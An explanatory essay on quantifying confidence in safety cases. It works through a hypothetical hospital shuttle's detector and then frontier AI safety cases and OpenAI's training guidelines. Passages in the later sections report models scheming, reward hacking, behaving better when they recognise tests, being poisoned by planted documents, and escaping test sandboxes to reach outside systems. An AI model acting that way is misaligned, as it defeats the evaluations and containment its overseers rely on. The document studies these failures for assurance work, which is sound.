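If there is a 5% chance that the record is void, 10,000 clean encounters give 94.996% confidence, and a million would not raise it above 95%. A developer who needs 99% confidence can't reach it if that chance is 1% or more. If the chance is 0.5%, about 5,290 clean encounters are enough.

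Small doubts about the process add up. If each of the eight process presumptions independently had a 1% chance of being false, and any false one voided the record, the record would have about an 8% chance of being void. Confidence in the claim would then be 88%.

Some faults only weaken a test record. If 2,000 of the test films were also in the training set, the remaining 1,000 would still support 63% confidence. A reviewer who thought there was a 10% chance of this overlap, and had no other doubts, would have confidence of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 63%, or about 92%.

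### When a clean result makes the record suspicious

Holding the 5% fixed is reasonable for a mix-up of versions, because a record of the wrong version is about as likely to be clean as a record of the right one. It is less reasonable for a counting script that prints "0 misses" whatever the detector does. A working script often reports misses, so a long clean record is also evidence that the script is broken.

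Suppose the reviewer has the more optimistic prior and initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the script always prints zero. If it does, the test result is not evidence either way, and the reviewer's confidence returns to 63%, where it was before the test.

| Clean encounters | Chance that the script is broken | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 84% |
| 3,000 | 17% | 92% |
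| 10,000 | 37% | 86% |

Beyond about 3,000 encounters, further clean results lower this reviewer's confidence. The effect would be unrealistically strong under the uniform prior. A reviewer with that prior expects a very poor detector, so 3,000 clean results would raise their suspicion of the script from 5% to 99%. Testing whether the script counts a few known misses would take an afternoon and remove this particular doubt.

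Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found the same effect in a more elaborate model. In their model, an expert assesses the claim that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. An oracle judges each test output, and they assume that a faulty oracle never reports a failure. In one example, the expert starts out 99.6% confident in the claim and sees 17,921 tests with no failure reported. The expert's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. A faulty oracle makes a faulty specification more likely, and a system built to a faulty specification is more likely to fail, so confidence in the claim drops to 66.8%.

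### Two arguments for one claim

The shuttle's case has two legs, the test and the development process. Suppose each leg has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the claim is in doubt only if both are. If the legs are independent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, compared with 5% for one leg alone.

But suppose there is also a 2% chance that a single process fault voids both legs. The labelling rule that left out anyone sitting down would do this, since it would spoil the training films and the test labels together. The chance that both legs are wrong is then

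0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 0.02245

or about 2.2%, nine times as much. Adding a third leg with the same weakness would only bring this down to 2.0%. Halving the chance of the shared fault would bring it down to 1.2%, so the developer would do better to spend its money on the labelling rule.

Littlewood and Wright built their model to study arguments with two legs. The first leg is the testing described above, and the second is verification, an attempt to prove that the system meets its specification. A British defence standard had suggested this combination. They assume that a system always passes verification against a wrong specification. The legs are linked because an expert who doubts the specification will probably doubt the oracle too.

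In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would have given 1.4%. In another, the expert is 80% sure that the specification is correct, the system passes verification, and 4,602 tests find no failure. These results leave a doubt of 0.022% if the oracle would be right even when the specification was wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is.

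Adding a second leg of evidence can lower confidence in a claim. In Littlewood and Wright's strangest example, confidence starts at 80%. Clean tests alone raise it to 99.96%, and successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, but the two together raise it to only 96.7%. The expert in the example believes that flawless software is very rare and that flawed software almost never passes verification against a correct specification. When the system passes, the expert therefore becomes more suspicious of the specification, and doubt about it rises from 0.04% to 3.7%.

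Littlewood and Wright found these examples through a numerical search. They admit that some of the beliefs in them look unrealistic, and they don't claim that real experts would run into the problem. Still, the examples are a good reason not to enter guesses into software for such models and trust the output, a danger they also warn about.

### The conservative bound

Few people can express their beliefs about a miss rate as a full probability distribution. A reviewer is more likely to say, "I'm 95% sure it's no worse than 1 in 1,000." In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) work out the worst case consistent with such a statement.

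Let x be the reviewer's doubt that the probability of failure on demand is at most y. With probability 1 − x the true value is somewhere between 0 and y, and the worst it can be is y. With probability x it is above y, and the worst it can be is 1, which means failure every time. The chance that the system fails on the next demand is therefore at most

(1 − x)y + x = y + x(1 − y)

If the system must fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, the reviewer can't have any doubt about a claim of 1 in 1,000, so the developer has to make a stronger claim. With a claim of 1 in 10,000 (y = 0.0001), the bound stays within 0.001 as long as the doubt, x, is no more than about 0.0009. The reviewer must then be 99.91% confident that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000.

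To reach that level of confidence with a uniform prior, the shuttle's developer would need about 70,000 clean encounters and a record with almost no chance of being void. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the reviewer would have to be more than 99.999% confident in an even stronger claim. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

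For the current detector, with x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, the bound is 51 misses per 1,000 encounters. That is more than 150 times the average miss rate under the uniform prior after 3,000 clean encounters, which is 0.33 per 1,000. The bound assumes that a detector over the limit misses every person, but staff would notice such a failure on the first morning.

If the developer could show separately that the detector never misses more than 1 in 100, the worst case would use that miss rate instead of 1, and the permitted doubt about the claim of 1 in 10,000 would rise from 0.09% to about 9%. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright mention such limits on how wrong the reviewer could be, but say the limits are harder to defend.

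### Why assessors lower the claim

Assessors often deal with doubt by accepting a weaker claim than the evidence seems to support. According to Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, assessors of the software that protects the Sizewell B reactor weakened the claimed figure by a factor of ten because they had doubts about the development process.

They use the integrity levels of IEC 61508 to explain why this makes sense. Level 2 covers failure probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Suppose an assessor thinks the most likely value is 3 in 1,000, in the middle of level 2, but is very unsure. A failure probability can't go below zero but can be much higher than expected, so the assessor's beliefs have a long tail toward higher probabilities. With a wide enough spread, the average is 1 in 100, at the edge of level 1, even though the assessor still thinks there is a 67% chance that the system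 is at level 2 or better.

In one experiment, twelve experts assessed a safety system, and their beliefs had roughly this shape. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that it was at level 2 or better, yet their average was also on the boundary with level 1. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright suggest lowering the level by two for a claim that rests mainly on process compliance and expert judgement.

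Weakening the claim helps if a poor process means the product is probably somewhat worse than it looks, but much less if the test record might be invalid. If the shuttle's developer weakened the claim to 1 miss in 100, 3,000 encounters without a miss would remove almost all the doubt that comes from testing too few people. The 5% chance that the tests were run on the wrong model would remain, so confidence still could not exceed 95% unless the reviewer had other grounds for believing the weaker claim.

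### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence and adds up doubts

The manifesto for *Assurance 2.0* gives a claim an initial confidence that is conditional on a list of doubts and assumptions. The author examines each doubt, and the sum of their significance contributes to a final figure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe a more developed version in which assessors check that the argument is logically sound, then look for defeaters, and only then estimate probabilities.

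To weigh a piece of evidence E for a claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure due to the statistician I. J. Good:

log [P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false)]

If the shuttle's detector misses 0.5 people per 1,000, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. If it misses 2 per 1,000, the chance is 0.25%, so a clean record favours the lower miss rate by about 90 to 1. A 5% chance that the script always prints zero makes a clean record more likely at either miss rate and reduces the ratio to about 5 to 1. In base-10 logarithms, the weight of the evidence drops from 2.0 to 0.7.

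Bloomfield and Rushby used to combine claims either by multiplying the confidence in each or by adding up the doubts, which is safer when the claims might be related. For the shuttle's eight claims with records of their own, at 95% confidence each, multiplying gives 66% and adding doubts gives 60%. Both figures fall with every layer of the argument and barely reflect its content. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, though they keep them for some kinds of step. Adding doubts suits the process presumptions because the record depends on all of them being true.

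Their new method depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. If the sub-claims cover different hazards, the assessor averages the doubts, weighting each by its hazard's share of the risk. If they are independent arguments for the same claim, the assessor multiplies the doubts, as with the shuttle's two legs. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

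They then multiply this 99.5% by confidence in the side-claim that the two arguments are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, and they conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But testing alone gave 95%, so by this calculation the developer would be better off deleting the static analysis. That seems wrong, because the test results still have value if the two methods share a weakness. If the reviewer falls back on 95% in that case, the total is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim is right only when the side-claim's failure would invalidate both arguments, as a shared labelling fault might.

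### Should anyone trust these numbers?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence. Most of the inventors had offered a single worked example with a plausible answer as evidence. Only two techniques came with any empirical assessment. In one assessment, 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale, and their judgements differed from the technique's results by about one point. The researchers who ran this assessment had also used the students' answers to set the technique's parameters. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but none of them had data on whether it did.

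Graydon and Holloway then looked for situations where each technique gives an implausible answer, and found them for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could adapt, and the third's example was unsuitable. Many of these techniques can hide missing evidence, or give different answers depending on how the case's author divides up the hazards.

One technique on their list rates a claim by the weighted average of its support, and applying an average to the shuttle shows both problems. Suppose the safety case covers six hazards of equal weight, and the developer has complete evidence for five but none for the sixth, which concerns people in wheelchairs. The average is 5/6, or 83%, which might look acceptable to a manager who sees only the total. If the author splits each of the five well-supported hazards into one for mornings and one for afternoons, and again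 gives every hazard equal weight, the average rises to 10/11, or 91%, even though the shuttle and the evidence are unchanged.

Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids these counterexamples. Weighting each hazard by its share of the risk solves the second problem, because splitting a hazard also splits its weight. Checking that the argument is sound before calculating an average should solve the first, because assessors should reject an argument with no evidence about wheelchairs. But this depends on people noticing the gap, since the calculation would still produce 83%.

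They also argue that words can mislead as badly as numbers, as when decision makers understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they acknowledge that managers relied on risk figures before the Challenger disaster despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners about whether anyone can obtain a reliable absolute probability. The paper still uses Assurance 2.0, because comparing parts of a case could help someone decide whether to deploy a system.

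A case can also be scored without estimating probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes Baconian probability, which counts how many of the listed defeaters an author has resolved. If the shuttle's author had listed eight defeaters and resolved seven, the score would be 7|8. This does not mean 87.5% confidence, and it does not show whether the unresolved defeater is a typing error or a missing test. An author could also improve the score by listing and resolving trivial defeaters.

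*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents confidence as a combination of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This is useful for separating doubts about the process from evidence against the claim. The chance that the shuttle's record is void would count as uncertainty, whereas footage of the detector missing a person would count as disbelief.

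Graydon and Holloway's objection is most serious when someone uses the result to decide whether a case passes. Nešić and colleagues (2021) describe the idea behind many techniques as accepting a claim once the calculated belief exceeds a set threshold. For the shuttle, a 90% threshold would pass the case with a 5% doubt about the record and fail it with a 6% doubt. Nobody can estimate such a doubt that precisely, because there are no statistics on how often test records turn out to be void. The calculation is more useful for finding which doubt matters most and what the developer could do about it. For example, more testing can't remove a process doubt, whether it is 2% or 20%.

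### What each remedy changes

The developer can respond to a 5% doubt about its record in several ways. The figures below use the uniform prior and assume that every new test is clean and, as before, that clean results don't make a record more suspicious.

| Action | Chance that all the test evidence is void | Confidence in 1 miss in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 90.3% |
| 3,000 more encounters under the same process | 5% | 94.8% |
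| An audit that would expose 80% of void records and finds nothing | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| That audit, and 7,000 more encounters under the same process | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| An independent retest with 3,000 encounters | 0.25% | 99.1% |
| The same retest, with an extra 2% chance that one fault voids both records | 2.2% | 97.1% |

The audit figure comes from Bayes' theorem. The probability that the record is void and passes the audit is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The probability that it is sound and passes is 0.95, if the auditors never reject a sound record. After a pass, the chance that the record is void is 0.01 / 0.96, or about 1%. If the auditors missed half of all void records, the chance would be 2.6%. If they found a fault, the developer would have to start again with no usable test evidence, but the hospital would know before the shuttle carried anyone.

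An independent retest needs no more films than the option in the second row of the table, but it adds nearly nine points of confidence instead of four and a half. The outside team should take the model file from the shuttle, film and label its own encounters, and count the misses with its own script. If the team does this, there is a 90.25% chance that both records are sound, which gives 6,000 clean encounters, and a 9.5% chance that exactly one is, which still gives 3,000. If the team borrowed the developer's labelling rules to save time, the last row of the table would be more realistic.

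A separately assured guard doesn't change confidence in the detector, but it reduces the harm if that confidence is misplaced. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a well-assured guard can increase both safety and confidence. A second, different detector probably improves safety too, but it adds less confidence because the two may not fail independently.

Suppose the shuttle also has a laser scanner that fails to stop it in at most 1 in 100 of the encounters the detector misses. With 90.3% confidence in the detector's limit, the conservative bound allows up to 98 misses per 1,000 encounters. With the scanner, the shuttle would fail to stop in at most 0.98 encounters per 1,000, just within the limit the engineers set for the detector alone. They would have to establish the 1 in 100 figure by testing the scanner on the kinds of encounter the detector misses. If there were also an independent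 1% chance that the scanner didn't work at all, the 0.98 would roughly double.

Restricted use can limit the risk while the developer collects better evidence. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright suggest giving a system a provisional rating and raising it after a period of operation. The hospital could run the shuttle with an attendant who can brake. At 50 encounters a day, the shuttle would have 3,000 in two months. These could serve as the independent retest if an outside team reviewed the footage and found no misses. Running only on a quiet part of the route with 5 encounters a day would expose fewer people, but collecting the same evidence would take about 20 months.

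A restriction can also remove a doubt directly. If 3 percentage points of the reviewer's 5% doubt came from a suspicion that the films from wet days were missing, running only in dry weather would reduce the doubt to 2%. Confidence in the claim for dry days would then be about 93%. The developer could film in the rain before asking the hospital to lift the restriction.

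## Do safety cases for frontier AI models rest on enough process evidence?

Safety cases for frontier AI models do not yet rest on enough process evidence, although OpenAI started asking for more in 2026. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Researchers have sketched safety cases for them, but most of these sketches rely on tests of the finished model. They contain much less about how the developer chose its data, controlled its changes or looked after its test records. A hospital can keep its shuttle off the road in the rain until the developer has better evidence, but it is harder to restrict a model that millions of people use for whatever they like.

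### From safety frameworks to safety cases

Most frontier developers began with a safety framework, a company-wide plan for testing dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 12 companies with such a framework, more than double the number at the start of that year.

A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) want developers to use safety cases to justify their frameworks. A developer would have to show that it followed its framework and explain why following it keeps risk acceptable.

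Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account. The objective is for the model to have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to do such harm, which is called an inability argument. Experts choose red lines, which are capabilities a model would need for serious harm, and testers report that the model hasn't crossed them. The evidence also includes a report from outsiders who attacked the model to find weaknesses, and a forecast of how much users could improve it after release. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that this would be enough for a real model.

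Nobody could test for that objective directly. If each year carried the same independent chance of disaster, supporting the figure at 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without one. The tests can only support a claim about what the model can do, and experts have to judge the risk from there. Makers of flight-control software face much the same problem, since they can't show by testing that they meet the required failure rate either.

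Inability arguments will no longer hold if models cross the red lines. A developer could then argue that safeguards prevent the harm, that the model reliably avoids causing it even though it could, or that other trusted AI systems have judged the model safe. According to Buhl and colleagues, researchers know much less about how to support these arguments.

The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases one of its research topics in 2024. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, institute staff Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that nobody can yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier systems. Their open questions include how to word the top claim and how far test results generalise.

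### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues, at York, think research on safety cases for frontier AI uses the term "safety case" but too little of the method. They list 13 examples, including papers, research sketches and company policies, and note that none of the research has been through formal peer review.

Their main objection is about timing. The usual argument in these sketches is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test for things like bird strikes, but they justify calling an aircraft safe by pointing to decisions they made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm, rather than to the absence of crashes in tests. A frontier developer could similarly explain why it filtered certain text out of the training data, or whether its managers considered the risks of a new architecture before anyone built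 it.

Feakins and colleagues also object to how little these researchers say about organisations. They read a 2025 paper from the AI Security Institute as implying that arguments about an organisation's training and culture matter only for systems with low capabilities. They suggest the opposite may be true. This seems right, because if reviewers can learn less from testing a very capable model, they have to rely more on the people who built it.

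The choice of hazards is another weak point. An influential paper by Clymer and colleagues considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. A safety case limited to such catastrophes could omit the psychological harm that a model does to many users by flattering them.

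Some of the diagrams also omit the argument connecting a claim to its evidence. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. A test report can show that the model failed certain hacking tasks, but someone still has to explain why those tasks are a good guide to what attackers could do with the model.

As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues draw a GSN argument that covers two dangers. The model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each danger, the argument has separate goals for development, deployment and the period afterwards.

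In the weapons example, the developer can't remove every dangerous text from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Some requests will still get through, so it adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as the model flattering people more because human raters liked flattery.

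Somebody has to make that decision even when a safeguard works well. Feakins and colleagues mention a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the remaining rate were 0.5% in actual use, a model that carried out a million tasks would scheme in 5,000 of them.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on how to weigh extreme risks. Risk assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but human extinction might count as infinitely severe, which would make even a tiny chance of it intolerable. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a developer stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so someone still has to decide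 what probability of extinction is acceptable.

The evidence in their diagram comes from published research, so it doesn't include records of any particular model. The diagram shows where evidence about development would go, but an author could complete it without stating who kept the training logs or whether the released model is the one the testers examined.

### Eight steps for a critical system

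Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers develop a critical system, such as an autopilot, in eight steps.

| Step | For an autopilot | Difficulty with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the crew | People will use the model in places nobody has listed |
| 2. System requirements | Hold the altitude within a set range | The model should be useful for almost anything |
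| 3. Hazard analysis | Find out what could cause harm, such as an uncommanded dive | A school and a bank have different hazards |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set failure rates, and let no single fault cause a catastrophe | Acceptable rates depend on the use |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that these requirements deal with every hazard | The list of hazards has no clear end |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the autopilot will work | Nobody can write down how a learned skill works |
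| 7. Implementation and verification | Build it and show that it meets the requirements | Testers mostly see only inputs and outputs |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that all of this is sufficient | The argument inherits every gap above |

Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult for a frontier model, as it does for the shuttle's detector. A frontier model also has no defined use, which makes steps 1 to 5 difficult.

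Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of safety requirements in the company and national frameworks they examined, or of adding a strong component to compensate for a weak one. Developers instead attacked their models in tests and then adjusted the same models, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They make an exception for a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier. The proposal covers steps 1, 4 and 7, but it doesn't explicitly cover hazard analysis, requirements validation or the assurance case, the steps they consider most important and most likely to go wrong.

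Their complaint about missing components is now partly out of date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including monitors and sandboxes (isolated test environments). This is an improvement, but a safety case would still have to show which hazards each layer covers and whether one fault could defeat several layers, which requires steps 3 and 5.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers choose representative uses of a model and carry out the whole process for those. They also describe how nuclear engineers design for chosen worst-case events, such as the largest credible tsunami. An equivalent for a frontier model might be a trained chemist with a month to spare and a way around the safeguards. A case that covered this person would also cover less skilled people with the same aim, but not someone with an aim that nobody had considered.

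### Replies to the critics

Buhl and colleagues, who proposed frontier safety cases, had already conceded some of this. In their 2024 paper, they call early safety cases experimental and advise decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods are more robust. They also recommend that developers sketch the argument during development, use it to find missing safeguards, and keep records that could later serve as evidence. After release, the developer would update the case at regular intervals or when something changed, such as when someone published a new way around the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper covers these steps briefly. Their complaint about timing applies better to the safety case sketches that followed the paper.

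Buhl and colleagues also say that a safety case must be about outcomes, so it can't conclude merely that the developer used the best available tests. This is right for the top claim, but an author could misread the rule as a reason to leave out process evidence that the supporting claims need.

The lack of a fixed context is a harder problem. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can examine every possible use of a general-purpose model, and suggest that developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead. A hospital that used a frontier model to answer patients' questions could then define the setting and the hazards. But the hospital didn't train the model, so it would depend on the developer for records of the data, the tests and the changes. If the developer kept these confidential, the hospital's case would have very little process evidence.

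Some critics doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI at all, and Bengio and colleagues describe the question as contested. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case has bad effects on researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Haddon-Cave had a similar worry about Goal Structuring Notation. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This fairly describes how a good safety case works, but a company has an obvious incentive to write a poor one if it wants to release a model.

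Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticise the frameworks behind these cases in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed five, dated from 2023 to 2025, and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or how it would estimate that risk. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, had standards for deployment and security but none for training.

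Collman and colleagues also add words that they think the companies left out. Where Google DeepMind refers to models that pose risks of severe harm, they insert "we assess to" before "pose". The distinction matters because a test that found no dangerous capability shows only that the testers didn't find one. Collman and colleagues also believe that an honest estimate would show that the risk of continuing is unacceptable. That belief depends on their view that superintelligence would probably end in disaster, but their point about tests is sound even if that view is wrong.

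### What tests of frontier models take for granted

The eight process presumptions behind the shuttle's test record also apply to frontier models, but some faults have the opposite effect because the shuttle's developer wants a high score, while someone making an inability argument wants a low one. If test questions leak into the training data, the model will look more capable than it is, which is the safer mistake. Wrong answer keys are more dangerous because they can make it look less capable. Suppose the red line is a score of 90%, the model answers 95% of questions correctly, and 10% of the answer keys are wrong. The model will score about 85.5% and appear to be below the line.

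How testers score cheating can also decide the result. A model that exploits a flaw in a task to earn a reward is said to be reward hacking. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks without cheating, passes 20 by exploiting the scoring script and fails the other 40. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard those 20 tasks. If the red line is 55%, the model crosses it only when cheating counts as success, so a developer who chose the scoring rule after the test could decide whether the model crossed the line. An assessor should therefore ask for a copy of the rule dated before the test.

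A test report also has to state how many attempts the test allowed. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who use prompt injection (writing inputs to get around a model's safeguards) succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. A reader who saw only the 7% figure could badly underestimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

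Matching file identifiers may not be enough to show that a test result applies to the released model, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. If it completed 3,000 tests without misbehaving, only 600 would count as evidence of how it behaves in use. They would support 45% confidence that it misbehaves in no more than 1 in 1,000 tasks, compared with 95% if it had recognised none of the tests.

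Training data are harder to check by sampling than the shuttle's films. According to Bengio and colleagues, an attacker may need to plant as few as 250 malicious documents to make a model behave badly when it receives a particular prompt. If the training set had 100 million documents, a random sample of 100,000 would have about a 22% chance of including one of the 250, and the reader would still have to recognise it as malicious. Records of where each batch came from would probably be a better defence than reading more documents.

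In 2026, the presumption that OpenAI's test and training environments were closed also failed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes another incident, in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. If an agent can get outside help, its score partly reflects the helper's ability. The results page wouldn't show this, so an assessor would need the network logs.

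Developers also have to connect such incidents to the claims they could undermine. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that even leading companies with safety frameworks often lacked a system for doing so. They also cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice. Outsiders can't tell whether some of these organisations keep excellent records in private.

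### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI has since proposed collecting more evidence during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity not found in aviation or nuclear power.

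The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the main guidelines. Several would produce evidence for process presumptions.

| Guideline | Presumption it would support | What an assessor could still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up training data with AI agents, manual review and quality checks | The data are sound | How much did people read themselves? |
| Penalise models that exploit their test environments | The score measures the intended skill | Does the grader catch tricks it hasn't seen before? |
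| Track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block progress | Behaviour in tests resembles behaviour in use | Who set the threshold, and when? |
| Attack the sandboxes with models from the training run | The environment is closed | Has anyone tried with a stronger model? |
| Keep transcripts of agents' actions in write-once storage | Nobody has altered the records | Did the system record every run? |
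| Alert a person on call and pause the run automatically | Staff notice failures and respond | What happened after the last ten alerts? |

This is much closer to what the York critics want than a set of tests run just before release. The write-once storage is particularly useful because it protects the records from both careless staff and the models, but it doesn't help if a transcript was never saved.

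The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need other arguments for earlier training and for deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case this way because decisions at one stage affect the others. For example, engineers might change a model's safeguards after training, much as a technician put version 2.4 on the shuttle. Separate cases could still work if each named the exact version it covered and someone checked that the versions matched.

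By November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process. The process divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A complete safety case would let an outsider trace that decision to the tests behind it.

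### Laws, codes and a proposed limit

Much of what developers promise in their frameworks is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. The companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. A thief with the weights could remove many of the safeguards in a developer's safety case.

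Governments have started to add requirements. Several new frameworks, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, emphasise transparency, model evaluations and incident reporting. Most date from 2025, and Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge their effect. Incident reports would help reviewers find failures that a safety case leaves out. A published evaluation helps less unless it includes enough detail for someone to check how the testers produced the result.

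OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices match the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI describes its approach as informed by standards such as ISO 42001, which is a weaker commitment than being certified to them. The framework's risk assessments apply to released models but only in some cases to models used internally, so a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before a full assessment was due.

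In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that OpenAI also wants mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities and will support state legislation until Congress acts.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in a proposal that InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026. They want shared standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before a model crossed a capability threshold, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can monitor the model. They leave open who would enforce the limits.

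Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. For a safety case, what the staff did during the delay matters more than its length.

OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Developers split a text into N pieces, called tokens, and calculate

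perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens) / N)

A lower perplexity means better prediction. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage a total log probability of −20. If one laboratory splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 12, their perplexities are about 7.4 and 5.3. Only the second model would fall below a threshold of 6, although both predict the passage equally well.

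OpenAI has published its models' progress on this measure, but outsiders can't verify the figures, which come from its internal code. Developers usually want their models to look capable, but under a limit, a company close to the threshold would want its perplexity to look worse, and could achieve that by choosing unusual test text. An independent assessor could avoid much of this by writing fresh passages, running every laboratory's model with the same script, and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. The assessor would also have to record each model file's identifier, as with the shuttle.
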